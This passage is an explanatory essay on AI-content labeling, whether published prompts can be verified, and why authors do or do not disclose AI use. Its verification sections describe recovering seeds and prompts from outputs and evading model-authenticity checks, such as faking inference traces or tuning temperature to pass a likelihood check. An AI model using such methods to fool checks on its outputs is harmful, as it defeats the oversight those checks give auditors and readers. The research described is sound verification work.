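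Platforms may care more about mass production than about missing labels. According to the same article, YouTube closed 16 channels with a combined 35 million subscribers in January 2026. It acted under a policy against "inauthentic content," and labeling their videos would not have protected the channels.

### How well platforms label

Platforms failed to label many AI posts in Indicator's first audit, in October 2025, although automatic labeling should be easy because the AI company has already marked the file. Pinterest did best but labeled only 55% of the AI posts, and TikTok labeled only videos from its own AI tool. Meta, Pinterest and TikTok did not dispute the findings and said that labeling would improve. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, concluded that disclosure "is not the highest priority for platforms."

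In the second audit, whether a post got a label depended on the tool that made it, the device that uploaded it and the site it went to.

Both audits were done before August 2026, so they measured promises rather than compliance with the EU or California laws. They also tested whether platforms recognize AI files, not whether uploaders answer disclosure forms truthfully. Repeating the audits in the EU today might produce higher scores because of better marking of AI files by OpenAI or Meta, but a platform that ignored the marks still wouldn't be breaking Article 50.

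When the EU rules arrived, AI-detection tools were often missing or unreliable. On August 12, Indicator reported that it had looked for such tools from 13 companies, found six, and fooled five of them. Most of the companies had until December to mark the output of their existing systems, so some may not have released their tools yet. The five failures are more worrying, because a regulator who relied on one of those tools could wrongly clear a file.

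Claire Wardle, a communications researcher at Cornell University, told Indicator after the first audit that researchers and regulators need to repeat such tests regularly and can't assume that a label system works just because a company has launched it. Article 50 makes such testing possible by letting authorities demand information from providers, but it doesn't require anyone to publish how often labels appear.

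### When nearly everything has a label

If AI helps make most content, an AI label may tell readers very little. Tech Policy Press' *AI disclosure labels risk becoming digital background noise* calls one version of this problem banner blindness, after the way people stop noticing ads on web pages. Another is inconsistency, since every platform words and places its labels differently and few users will learn them all. The EU icon could make labels more consistent if platforms adopt it, but it might also worsen banner blindness.

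The Code's drafters asked researchers how to keep notices meaningful if a "spam" of AI labels led users to ignore them. The Dutch research program AlgoSoc replied in writing that the notices' design should be based on research into what users need to know, which depends on what Article 50 is meant to achieve.

For text, the exception for reviewed work keeps the label fairly rare and changes what it means. A publisher who has checked an AI-written article doesn't need a label, so a compulsory one suggests that nobody took responsibility for checking the article. That is more useful to a reader than knowing that AI was involved. But few readers will know the exception exists, and publishers who label their reviewed articles out of honesty will look the same as those who reviewed nothing.

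Images have no such exception, so labels on them could become very common. If nearly every picture had a label, the ones without would stand out, so labeling could be useful even if viewers came to ignore the labels, which is the usual objection. A missing label would be good evidence that a picture was genuine, but only if platforms caught almost every AI-made picture.

Suppose AI made 100 of the 1,000 pictures in a feed. A platform labels 67% of the AI pictures, the best rate in Indicator's second audit, and never labels a real photograph by mistake. It misses 33 AI pictures, so viewers who assume an unlabeled picture is real will be wrong about 4% of the time (33 of 933). If AI made 900 of the 1,000 pictures, the same platform would miss 297, and those viewers would be wrong about 75% of the time (297 of 397).

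The platform got no worse at labeling, but its labels became misleading. Labeling some items makes people mistakenly believe the rest, which researchers call an implied truth effect. Digital Watch's *Information Quality and Integrity* (2026), a workshop report, lists this among the side effects that Pascal Schneiders found in a review of research on labels, along with labels becoming less effective over time. A rule that covers only some AI content may therefore do more harm as AI content spreads, and the feeds where AI pictures are most common need the most complete labeling.

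Even with better compliance, the label wouldn't show how AI contributed, which Ntampaka and colleagues wanted authors to explain. In the EU scheme, publishers would have to put that explanation in the optional layer behind the icon, where they can say what the AI changed. The Code doesn't mention using that layer to disclose what they asked the AI to do.

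## Can outsiders check a published prompt?

Suppose Joan Petrie's city does more than any of these laws require and prints her prompt under the water-quality article, including the instruction "Keep the tone reassuring." A resident might suspect that she typed something else. The obvious check is to run the printed prompt through the same software and see whether it produces the same article.

Whether outsiders can check a published prompt depends mostly on whether they can get a copy of the model. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights (the trained numbers a model runs on) anyone can download. Others host their models only on their own servers. An outsider can usually regenerate a picture from an open-weight model almost exactly, but can rarely do the same for text from a hosted chatbot.

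### Regenerating a picture

If Petrie's image generator uses an open-weight model, a resident can enter Petrie's prompt, settings and seed (41207) at home. Fixing the seed removes all chance from the process.

Hugging Face's *Reproducibility*, a guide to a popular library for running diffusion models, explains how to get the same picture "within a certain tolerance range" but warns that even an identical seed doesn't guarantee an identical result. A different graphics chip can also change the output slightly. The resident should therefore expect a picture that matches Petrie's apart from faint variations.

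Researchers can work out the seed from the picture alone because it leaves such a strong trace. In *Prompt Pirates Need a Map*, Mächtle, Shetty and colleagues (2025) describe software they wrote that produces the starting noise for every possible seed, compares each one with a compressed version of the finished picture, and selects the closest match. The standard version of Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight model, uses only 100,000 seeds, and the software found the right one in all 1,000 trials, taking 85 seconds on average. Several other popular programs allow about 4.3 billion seeds, and for these the team could recover the seeds of about 95% of the pictures it studied from the art-sharing site CivitAI, taking 140 minutes per picture.

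Mächtle and colleagues treat this as a security flaw, because people sell good prompts and a thief who knows the seed can guess the prompt more easily. They want toolmakers to use a larger range of seeds. A resident can use the same flaw to check whether 41207 is the true seed without trusting Petrie. Using more seeds would do little harm to honest disclosure, since someone who already has the seed needs to try only that one.

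Outsiders can also check the prompt if they have the right seed. The team changed one style phrase in each of 1,000 prompts, kept the seed, and measured how different the new pictures looked on a scale where 0 means identical. The typical difference was about 0.4, compared with about 0.7 when they kept the words and changed the seed. If the city had printed "neutral mood" in place of "reassuring mood," the regenerated picture would probably look visibly different from the published one. If the city had printed the true prompt without the seed, the resident's picture would look even less like Petrie's, and she might wrongly conclude that the city had lied.

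### Regenerating an article

Text should be just as easy to repeat. Most language models have a setting called temperature, which controls how much chance affects the choice of each token (a word or part of a word). At zero, the model always takes the likeliest token, so the same prompt ought to give the same answer.

Rerunning a published prompt often doesn't reproduce the original output, even at temperature zero. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, describes a test in which researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at that setting. They got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. They first diverged on Feynman's birthplace, which 992 gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City."

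The cause is rounding. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers affects the sum. If a program adds 0.1 to 10²⁰ and then subtracts 10²⁰, it gets 0, because the 0.1 is lost to rounding. If it subtracts 10²⁰ from 10²⁰ first and then adds 0.1, it gets 0.1. A server handles many people's requests in batches, and the size of the batch changes the order of the additions. Petrie's answer may therefore depend on how many other people were using the service at that moment. The rounding errors are tiny, but when two words are almost equally likely, they can change which one the model picks, and every later word builds on that choice. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long workings before they answer.

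Engineers can fix this by rewriting the calculations so that batch size no longer matters. When Thinking Machines Lab did so, all 1,000 answers came out the same. In a separate speed test, the fix lengthened a job from 26 seconds to 42. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% for a similar fix in SGLang, a program for running language models. SGLang also lets users set a seed, so they can repeat an answer even at temperatures above zero. With an open-weight model and this kind of software, a writer can publish text that others with the same set-up can regenerate word for word.

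Petrie used a hosted chatbot, and a resident who tries to repeat her request will run into several obstacles:

- **Randomness.** OpenAI (2023) gave developers a seed setting that would make answers "mostly" identical. The company's current reference page, OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, lists the setting as deprecated and warns that "Determinism is not guaranteed." Microsoft warns its own customers that longer answers are generally less repeatable even with a seed. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Astra doesn't let developers choose the temperature at all.
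- **Hidden instructions.** The company's system prompt also shaped the answer, and the resident can't know whether it has changed.
- **Replaced models.** OpenAI changed the model behind its `chat-latest` label, which tracks the one in ChatGPT, on June 24, August 6, October 7 and November 24, 2026. If Petrie had drafted her article with it in July, a resident who tried the prompt in December would be three models too late.
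- **Long conversations.** When a session grows too long, software may condense the earlier part so that the model can continue. OpenAI calls this compaction. The model then works from a shortened version that may not appear in the user's copy of the chat.
- **Editing.** Petrie changed the chatbot's draft by hand, so even a perfect rerun would not produce the published article. The resident would need the unedited draft.

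### How likely was this text?

Imagine that the city publishes the draft and every obstacle disappears except random sampling. The resident still shouldn't expect to see the same draft again. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities that the model gave to each of its tokens:

P(text) = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × … × pₙ

If a 300-token passage of the draft (roughly 225 words) has a geometric average probability of 0.6 per token, the chance of generating exactly that passage again is 0.6³⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10⁶⁷. Requiring an exact match is therefore useless as a test, because an honest author would almost certainly fail it.

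A better test is to compare how likely the text is under two prompts. Suppose the resident suspects that Petrie really typed "Keep the tone neutral." She runs the draft through the model once after each prompt and records the probability of each token. Suppose the tokens are on average 0.05 nats more likely under the printed prompt. A nat is a unit for comparing probabilities on a logarithmic scale, and 0.05 nats means about 5% more likely. For a single token, that difference is almost no evidence, but over 300 tokens it adds up to 15 nats, which makes the whole passage e¹⁵, or about 3 million, times more likely under the printed prompt.

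The 0.05 is an assumption, and the true figure would depend on the model, the text and how different the two prompts are. Editing also weakens the result. If only 150 of the chatbot's tokens survive in the published article, the same advantage gives about 1,800 to one, and if 60 survive, it gives 20 to one. Petrie's own sentences could shift the result in either direction.

The ratio of 3 million to one compares Petrie's printed prompt only with the alternative that the resident thought of. A third prompt, such as "Write this up for worried parents," might fit the draft better than both, so the ratio doesn't mean that Petrie is almost certainly telling the truth.

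The test also requires access that few outsiders have. The resident needs the exact model, the hidden instructions, the text of the PDF as the chatbot read it, and the model's probability for every token in a draft she supplies. The probabilities are easy to get with an open-weight model, because she can feed in the prompt and the draft together and read them all off in one pass.

Hosted services rarely offer this. OpenAI's interface can return probabilities for the tokens a model writes in its answer, but it has no setting for scoring somebody else's text, and GPT-6 Astra returns no probabilities at all. *Black-Box Membership Inference via Word-Level Probability Estimation* (2026), a paper on detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, reports the same limitation in many proprietary models. Reasoning models are also harder to check because their working influences the final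 answer, and the resident usually can't see all of it. So in most cases, only the company behind the chatbot could run the test on Petrie's draft.

A cruder test needs no special access. The resident could run both prompts 20 times each and compare how often the nitrate error appears. Eight errors under "reassuring" and two under "neutral" would be weak evidence for the printed prompt, provided the company hasn't replaced the model since.

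### Prompts written to fit

A prompt can pass all these comparisons and still be false. Suppose Petrie regrets the word "reassuring." She knows what she typed, so she can easily write a more respectable version: "Summarize this report for residents in 300 words. Use plain language and avoid causing unnecessary alarm." A chatbot would probably write much the same article from either prompt. If the true prompt fits the draft better by only 0.005 nats per token, a 300-token draft is about 4.5 times as likely under the true prompt as under the false one. The resident couldn't calculate that ratio, since she doesn't have the true prompt.

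Software can also work backwards from a text to a prompt. *Language Model Inversion* (2023) illustrates the problem with the answer "Bogota," which probably came from a question about the capital of Colombia. Early methods needed the model's probabilities or dozens of answers to the same prompt. *Reverse Prompt Engineering* (2024) used only five answers, without access to the model's internals.

Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) describe a method in *PTP* that reconstructs a prompt from a single answer. They have the target model write many short texts, reverse the order of the tokens, and train a second model to predict the previous token instead of the next one. After further training on 400 real prompts and their answers, the second model can read an answer from the end and continue backwards until it has written a prompt. On 100 test prompts, its exact-match score was about 65 out of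 100. When the researchers gave the reconstructed prompts to the target model, the new answers scored about 62 against the original answers.

These were easy conditions. The target was a small model, and the prompts were only 25 to 30 tokens long, with no 38-page PDF attached. With answers from GPT-4o, the method recovered the meaning of a prompt much better than its wording, but a dishonest author doesn't need the original wording. Suhail and colleagues point out that many different prompts lead to similar answers, and their method can produce several candidates for one text. That would leave an investigator unsure which prompt is real, and Petrie could print the candidate that made her city look best.

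A passing score therefore shows that a prompt could have produced the text, but not that it did. In *DiFR*, Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025) similarly distinguish "reconstructability" from "generation authenticity." Their concern is that companies renting out access to open-weight models might secretly run a cheaper version. One existing check compares traces of the model's internal calculations. A dishonest company could write any text, run it through the correct model and submit perfect traces, even though the model didn't write the text.

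Their solution is to share the seed. The checker goes through the text with the same model, prompt and seed, and finds which token the model would have picked at each position. If a token differs because of rounding, the checker continues from the company's version, so that one difference doesn't affect the rest of the check. In tests, more than 98% of the tokens matched.

If the printed prompt and seed regenerated all 300 tokens of Petrie's draft, the tiny probability given earlier would rule out coincidence. Searching for a seed that made an unrelated prompt produce the draft wouldn't work either. Even if she tried 4.3 billion seeds, her chance of success would be roughly 1 in 10⁵⁷. She could put the finished draft into the prompt and tell the model to copy it, but anyone who read the prompt would notice.

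Karvonen and colleagues tested for wrong models, settings and seeds but not for false prompts, so it is unclear how reliably the method would detect a published prompt with one word changed. The method also requires the model's weights, so outsiders can't use it on most commercial chatbots. Without the seed, a checker has to compare likelihoods instead, which can take five to ten times as much text. Karvonen and colleagues got a degraded model past this weaker check by adjusting its temperature until its average score looked normal.

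### Records that the author doesn't control

Outsiders can't rerun a hosted chatbot exactly, so to check a published prompt they need a record from the time of writing, and it should be one the author couldn't have changed.

The simplest check is a transcript on the provider's website. Several chatbots let users create a public link to a conversation. If the newsletter included one, residents could see Petrie's prompt and the draft together on a page she can't edit. Faking the transcript would be difficult. If she started a new chat with a more respectable prompt, the chatbot would write a different draft, and she would have to publish an article based on that one. If she dictated the old draft to the chatbot, the transcript would show the dictation.

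Someone who publishes a link to her AI conversation could have held 20 conversations and shared only the most presentable one. The transcript also leaves out the model's hidden instructions, and it may become unavailable if she deletes the link or the company closes the service.

Petrie could keep the record herself and have someone else vouch for its date. She would put the prompt, the PDF and the draft into one file, compute its hash and send only the hash to a time-stamping service, which adds the date and signs the result without seeing the contents. If a reporter asks about the article six months later, Petrie can hand over the file, and the reporter can check that its hash matches the signed one. If she stamps a short prompt by itself, she should add some random characters first. Otherwise anyone could compute the hashes of "Keep the tone reassuring" and a few alternatives and see which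 one matches.

A time stamp rules out a prompt that Petrie invented after the reporter called, but not one she invented on the day of publication. The stamp would be stronger evidence if she got it before running the prompt, because she couldn't tailor the prompt to a text that didn't exist yet. Medical researchers similarly register the plan for a trial before they collect data. She could still stamp ten prompts and reveal only one, so the service would also need to publish a list of everything she had stamped.

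The provider could do more by signing a log of the whole exchange. A useful log would include the prompt, the hashes of any uploaded files, the model version, the hidden instructions (or at least their hash), the answer and the time. C2PA already lets image generators sign their prompts and settings. *EigenAI* (2026) describes a system for text in which the operator of an open-weight model issues a receipt with the seed and the rule for choosing tokens, so anyone with the right equipment can repeat the run. In a test of 10,000 runs on the same type of graphics chip, the hashes of the prompt, the model's calculations and the output all matched. A different type of chip gave slightly different numbers, so checkers need the same type.

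With a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run, so residents would have to trust the company's signature. That is still better than trusting Petrie, because an AI company has little reason to care how one city describes its water. The signature is much less reassuring when the company is vouching for its own claim, as Anthropic would be if it signed the log of Claude's search for enzymes. An outside time stamp from the day of the search would at least show that nobody had rewritten the log after the argument with the Copenhagen biologists began.

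### When agents take thousands of steps

All these methods assume there is one prompt to check, but agents make that less and less true. With the tools in OpenAI's changelog, a developer can have a model delegate work to other agents, schedule its own follow-up tasks, and let another model approve or refuse some of its permission requests. A person may type one instruction, and models then write nearly all the later prompts.

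The provider will often have a record. Since October 2026, developers using OpenAI's Agents API have been able to retrieve the main agent's messages and tool calls one turn at a time, though someone still has to read them.

Reading a random sample of a log is likely to catch only common problems. Suppose a log has 10,000 steps and an auditor reads 100 of them. If the agents did something improper in 100 steps, the auditor has about a 64% chance of seeing at least one. If they did so in only one step, the chance is 1%. A single step can matter a great deal, for instance if an agent copied its main idea from someone else's unpublished work.

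A short extract would be more useful to most readers than the full log. It could contain everything people typed, a list of the files and websites the agents opened, the decisions a person approved, and the final output. With the enzyme search, for example, anyone could check the list of files for material from Copenhagen. The extract could also include programs the agents wrote, since outsiders can rerun them. The publisher could store the rest and print its hash, so an auditor who later obtained the full log could tell whether it was the original and whether the extract had left anything out.

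### Checking the process and checking the content

A resident can look in the city's PDF and find out in a minute whether nitrate rose. She doesn't need to check the prompt or know whether Petrie wrote the article with a chatbot.

Verifying the process would not make the article true. The chatbot's first draft had a real prompt, and the provider could have signed it. With a seed and an open-weight model, outsiders could have regenerated the draft token for token, but its claim that nitrate fell would still have been false. An accurate article might also come with an invented prompt. This is why Lloyd's standards call for the prompts and, separately, a named person who has checked the facts.

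Checking how a work was produced is more useful when its content is slow to check, as with Fairless's 80 pages of calculations. A reader who can confirm from a log that the author reran the calculations on every tenth page has a reason to trust the pages that nobody else will read.

Being able to check the prompt also matters when an article contains no errors but leaves out the rise in nitrate. A resident with the PDF could see the omission, but she couldn't tell whether the city had asked for reassurance or the chatbot had chosen other figures unless she had a prompt she had reason to trust.

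## Who discloses when disclosure is voluntary?

Most people who write with AI publish nothing about how they did it. Russell and colleagues read 100 American newspaper articles flagged by the AI detector Pangram and found a disclosure in five. Most leading journals tell authors to report AI use, but counts so far suggest that scientists disclose it even less often. Mathematicians have very recently become an exception.

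### Scientific papers

Avi Staiman argues for asking authors to take responsibility instead of asking how they used AI, partly because they so rarely answer. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Why Authors Aren't Disclosing AI Use* (2026), 62% of researchers say they have used AI at some point in their research or publishing, while a study of 200 randomly chosen articles found AI declarations in two.

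The largest count comes from He and Bu's *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025). About 70% of the 5,114 leading journals they examined had a policy on AI, nearly always one that required disclosure. They then searched the full text of 75,172 papers from 2023 onward and found that 76, about 0.1%, disclosed help from an AI writing tool. The rate rose to 0.43% in the first quarter of 2025, but a statistical analysis of the wording suggested that by then AI use was about 40 times as common as disclosure.

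That ratio overstates how many authors broke a rule. He and Bu looked for disclosures only in the methods and acknowledgments sections, and a few journals collect them in a cover letter or submission form that readers never see. Their analysis also can't distinguish AI-polished sentences from AI-generated ones, and some journals exempt light polishing. Still, if nine out of ten papers without a disclosure had an excuse like these, about four papers would have broken a rule for every one that disclosed.

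Journals' AI policies seem to have made little difference. AI text spread as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one. Two-thirds of the papers that disclosed AI use appeared in journals with a policy, about what one would expect if 70% of journals have a policy and policies have no effect on disclosure. This comparison is rough because journals differ in size and some of the policies may have been new.

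Authors treat a disclosure requirement as voluntary when nobody enforces it. Staiman, who has trained more than 30,000 researchers, often asks them why they don't report their AI use. Some are betting that publishers won't check. One doesn't report using AI for any task he could have done himself. Others think of AI help as a kind of plagiarism, so they try to hide it. Staiman's company is getting more and more requests to remove signs of AI from texts.

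He and Bu attribute some of the nondisclosure to authors' fear for their reputations. Alex Glynn, a data scientist at the University of Louisville, does not accept that. "I would describe it as a lie," Glynn told Bradford in *AI Policies Fail to Reduce Undisclosed AI Use*, comparing it to hiding a conflict of interest. Glynn also wants journals to drop exemptions for "light editing," because nobody can say where it ends. "Lie" is a fair word when an author reads the rule and ignores it, but too strong when an author used the Copilot button in Microsoft Word and never thought of it as AI. The two cases can't be told apart in the published counts.

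### Mathematics

In April 2026, 4% of new mathematics preprints (papers that authors post online, usually before journal review) acknowledged AI use. By August, 25% did, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research, according to Abrishami in *In August, 25% of math preprints acknowledged AI use*. By late November, about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?* (2026).

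For *On AI statements in mathematics papers* (2026), De Bie, a mathematician at Ghent University, opened all 152 new preprints in two fields from September 14 to 18.

| Statement in the paper | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85 | 55.9% |
| AI helped with the mathematics | 53 | 34.9% |
| AI helped only with language, typesetting or figures | 8 | 5.3% |
| The authors used no AI | 6 | 3.9% |

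De Bie then wrote individually to all these papers' authors, asking those without a statement to add one. Thirty-three replies came back, some written by AI, and several authors promised to add a statement in their next revision. So at least some of the statements were missing because of an oversight that a polite email could fix. Some authors who had used no AI needed persuading that this was worth stating.

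Undisclosed use is harder to measure. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026) studied disclosed uses and notes that its data can't show the rest. Detection gives some idea of the total. *SnapJudge* (2026) examined images of mathematical text and classed 23.1% of prose passages and 17.6% of proof passages as AI-generated in August, when 25% of preprints acknowledged AI. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the detector's are shares of passages, not papers. If AI wrote half the prose in each paper that used it, 46% of papers would have contained AI prose, nearly twice the share that acknowledged AI. That gap would still be far smaller than the 40 to one that He and Bu estimated for science in early 2025.

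Mathematicians probably find it easier to admit to using AI because a proof's correctness doesn't depend on who found it, and other mathematicians can check it. They also face pressure from colleagues. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026) asks authors to include a section on the tools and computing resources they used. Springer has told the editors of the journal De Bie serves that it will require AI statements with new submissions by the end of the year.

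The statements vary widely in detail. De Bie wants authors to name the model, the theorem or section it worked on, and whether it explored ideas, proved results or reviewed them. Some authors refuse to name the model at all. In *On AI Disclosures*, Kretschmer (2026) argues that journals should demand detail and begins with an example. Kretschmer, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, wrote all the text without AI but used GPT-5.6 Sol to find examples and legal precedents, help build the bibliography, and recall words from their definitions. This level-three statement includes no prompts, but it lets a reader guess which sentences might contain an AI mistake.

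### Why silence ought to unravel

About half of mathematicians still make no statement, so a reader can't conclude much when one is missing. In separate 1981 papers, the economists Grossman and Milgrom showed when buyers can draw conclusions from the silence of sellers who know the quality of their goods. The same argument applies to authors who know how they made an article.

Suppose Alma, Boris, Carla and Dov each use a chatbot to write an article from a long report. Alma checks every figure against the source, Boris checks most of them, Carla corrects only the spelling, and Dov uses the draft without reading it. Readers who knew this would value the articles at 100, 70, 40 and 10. But the articles look equally polished, so readers know the four values but can't tell which article has which value.

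Suppose disclosure is free and readers can verify it. If none of the four authors discloses, readers value each article at the average, 55. Alma's article is worth 100, so she publishes her process. The average for the three silent authors falls to 40, so Boris, whose article is worth 70, discloses too. That leaves Carla and Dov with an average of 25, and Carla discloses because her article is worth more than that. Dov gains nothing by disclosing, but readers now know that his article is the worst because he is the only one still silent. Economists call this unraveling.

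If disclosing lowers each person's payoff by 20, through lost time or embarrassment, Alma ends up with 80 and Boris with 50, which is still better than staying silent. Carla would get 20 by disclosing and 25 by staying silent along with Dov, so she stays silent.

| Author | Value if readers knew | Free, verifiable disclosure | Disclosure costs 20 | Readers can't verify anything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
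| Alma | 100 | Discloses, gets 100 | Discloses, gets 80 | 55 |
| Boris | 70 | Discloses, gets 70 | Discloses, gets 50 | 55 |
| Carla | 40 | Discloses, gets 40 | Silent, gets 25 | 55 |
| Dov | 10 | Silent, gets 10 | Silent, gets 25 | 55 |

The last column matters most for published prompts. If readers can't check a statement, Dov can copy Alma's word for word. Readers who realize this will ignore every statement, and all four authors will be back at the average. Something similar may be happening at ICLR, where Mohapatra and Pruthi found the same disclosure in 95 papers. Punishing liars would help. But Dov would gain 90 if readers believed his copied statement, so if only one lie in ten were discovered, the punishment would have to cost him more than 900 to deter him.

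More authors disclose when the cost is lower. At a cost of 10, Carla would get 30 by disclosing, so she would disclose. At any cost above 45, even Alma would not. Much of what Staiman recommends to journals is meant to lower the cost. Staiman says that proper disclosure under current guidelines can take hours, and that some journals want screenshots of every chatbot exchange while others want one general sentence. In the sequel in The Scholarly Kitchen, Staiman proposes badges like those for open data, thank-you notes from editors, and an explicit promise that AI use won't be grounds for rejection. The promise would probably encourage more disclosure than the badges.

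Unlike Alma and Dov, real authors can also disclose only the flattering part. Joan Petrie could truthfully print that she checked every figure and leave out her prompt, and readers can't hold the omission against her if they don't know about it.

### Claims to have used no AI

In that example, all four authors used AI and readers cared about the checking. If readers or editors instead mark down AI use itself, they value most the authors who used none. The theory then predicts that those authors will say so and that very few others will admit to using AI, because the admission would count against them.

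In 2026, NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, required papers in its position paper track, where authors argue for a point of view, to be substantially human-written. NeurIPS (2026) allowed AI only for copyediting and similar peripheral changes, on the grounds that AI-generated text can differ greatly from what its authors meant. An author whose chatbot wrote the argument could only lose by describing the process. The Authors Guild, which represents American writers, introduced a "Human Authored" mark for books in 2025. The mark relies on the writer's own word.

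Mathematics shows the opposite pattern. In De Bie's sample, authors reported AI help with the mathematics in 53 papers and said they had used none in six. If mathematicians thought much less of theorems proved with AI help, more papers should have disclaimed it than reported it. De Bie's own article includes a "no AI" statement that covers the text and every email to the authors.

### The penalty for admitting it

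Outside mathematics, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people who disclosed using AI were trusted less than those who didn't. In its 13 experiments, more than 3,000 participants judged people including professors, managers, analysts and creative workers. Participants trusted those who disclosed AI use less because they saw their work as less legitimate, meaning less in keeping with how such work ought to be done. This happened whether the disclosure was voluntary or compulsory, and even when participants already knew that AI was involved.

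Disclosing AI use can also hurt an author's standing or income. Projects on Kickstarter raised less money when their creators disclosed AI. In Denmark, the entrepreneur Martin Thorborg used AI while writing an autobiography, and the culture minister, Zenia Stampe, concluded that he had not written the book. Bjerre (2026) disagrees in *AI Does Not Necessarily Subtract From Human Authorship*, arguing that an author is whoever can answer for the text. Writers who followed the dispute would learn that mentioning AI can start an argument about whether they wrote the book, but not what happens to writers who don't mention it.

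Some authors have more to lose by disclosing than others. He and Bu found that AI text grew fastest in papers from countries where English isn't the main language, and reviewers may already judge authors from those countries more harshly for needing help with their English.

### The penalty for being found out

In one of their experiments, Schilke and Reimann found that people were trusted less when a third party exposed their AI use than when they disclosed it themselves. Staying silent can still preserve more trust on average if exposure is unlikely. For example, if disclosure always lowered trust in an author by 20 points and exposure lowered it by 60, staying silent would lose the author less trust on average as long as the chance of exposure was below one in three.

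For ordinary writing, the chance is probably much lower than that. In *Perceived Trust and Transparency in AI-Altered vs. Human-Written LinkedIn Posts*, Joos, Bouleimen and colleagues (2026) had two AI models rewrite six real posts from before 2020 using four prompts, then showed 214 people a mixture of originals and rewrites without labels. The rewriting had no detectable effect on how trustworthy or transparent a post seemed. When asked which posts a person had written without AI, participants were right 49% of the time, and when unsure they tended to assume a human author.

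That default undermines unraveling, which depends on readers treating silence as a bad sign. One of the four prompts told the AI to add an idea that wasn't in the original post, and readers rated those posts as more trustworthy and more transparent. The posts were short and by strangers, and nothing depended on the readers' answers, so a colleague who knows the author might judge more accurately.

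Readers sometimes accuse authors of using AI. Dibia (2026), in *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, analyzed 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers and found the accusation in 38 reviews (4.4%). It was far more common for books about generative AI, at 13 of 37 reviews, but appeared in every category, with gardening books having the next highest rate. Reviewers often used "AI-generated" only as an insult for shallow writing. In a few cases, several reviewers of the same book independently pointed to evidence, such as leftover chatbot responses in the text or an author who didn't seem to exist.

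The consequences were mild even for the book with the most accusations of AI use, which still had 4.1 stars although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI. Dibia also describes research by Chakrabarty and colleagues, who ran an AI detector on 14,419 self-published novels and matched them to sales records. None of the books with substantial AI text disclosed it, but they sold on a commercial scale and took top-ranked positions from books without any.

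Errors can expose undisclosed AI use. In May 2025, the Chicago Sun-Times printed a summer reading list of 15 books, ten of which did not exist. A freelance writer, Marco Buscaglia, had used a chatbot to compile the list for King Features, a company that supplies articles to newspapers, and had not checked the titles. Readers noticed the invented books, and King Features, which said Buscaglia had not disclosed the AI use, stopped working with him. If he had replaced the false titles with real ones, a chatbot would still have compiled the list, but probably nobody would have asked how it was made.

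Those who get exposed are therefore mostly careless authors. Petrie caught her chatbot's nitrate error before publication, so she risks little by saying nothing and has less reason to disclose. In the economists' argument, by contrast, the careful author, Alma, disclosed first.

### When people think disclosure is needed

Authors may also stay silent because they think there is nothing to report. Fang and colleagues gave each of 727 American adults a short description of somebody writing with AI. Participants imagined themselves as either the writer or a reader and answered yes or no to whether disclosure was necessary.

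Writers were much less likely than readers to think disclosure necessary, with odds about 80% lower in the basic comparison. If 80% of readers thought it necessary, for example, only about 45% of writers would agree. Fang and colleagues suggest that people give themselves too much credit for what they make with AI, or that they stop noticing AI because it has become such an ordinary part of writing software.

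The gap between readers and writers depended heavily on whether the writer or the AI led the work. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI toward it, readers saw much less need for disclosure and writers saw slightly more. Together, these two effects almost close the gap in the published figures. The gap is widest when the AI took the lead, so writers underestimate the demand for disclosure most when readers most want it. Petrie's short prompt, which left most decisions to the chatbot, is close to such a case.

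Participants also wanted disclosure more when the writer had pasted in the AI's text almost unchanged, and less when the writer could have produced something similar alone. Many readers would accept the rule of the researcher who told Staiman that he doesn't report tasks he could have done himself. Participants' views didn't depend on how hard the writer had worked, or on whether the text was meant to entertain, teach or help someone evaluate the writer.

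These were judgments about imaginary cases, and many people who call disclosure necessary may skip it when their own name is on the work. Some platforms try to change the incentive. Fang and colleagues report that Medium, a blogging site, limits the audience and earnings of undisclosed AI-generated writing. In the earlier example, this policy would reduce what Dov gains by staying silent. That could lead him to disclose even if he feels no obligation to, but only if Medium can detect undisclosed AI use.

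### Privacy, secrets and copyright

Some authors have reasons for not disclosing that are unrelated to stigma. A reporter might paste notes from a confidential interview into a chatbot and ask for a timeline of events. Publishing that prompt would identify the source. The reporter could black out the names, but then nobody could expect to reproduce the result, because the chatbot worked from the full notes. Even a level-three statement is risky, because a lawyer could use the tool's name and the date to work out which company to ask for the notes.

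WITNESS has warned that signed records raise the same problem for photographs and video. The time and place attached to a phone video may be enough to identify the only person who was there. If an activist removes the record for safety, the file looks the same as one from someone who removed it to hide AI use.

Businesses also have secrets to protect. A company loses trade-secret protection for anything it publishes, and good prompts are valuable enough that people sell them. An illustrator who disclosed instructions refined over months would be giving them to competitors. Large companies sometimes publish their prompts anyway. Anthropic published its protein-design prompt, but it sells access to Claude, so a prompt that shows Claude doing impressive work is also an advertisement. The illustrator sells the pictures and gets no such benefit.

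Copyright gives authors another reason to be careful about what they reveal. The US Copyright Office protects only what a person created, and it tells applicants to identify any AI-made material that is more than trivial. It registered Kris Kashtanova's comic book *Zarya of the Dawn* in 2022, then learned from Kashtanova's social media posts that the image generator Midjourney had made the pictures. In February 2023 it therefore replaced the registration with a narrower one that covered the text and the arrangement of the book but not the individual images.

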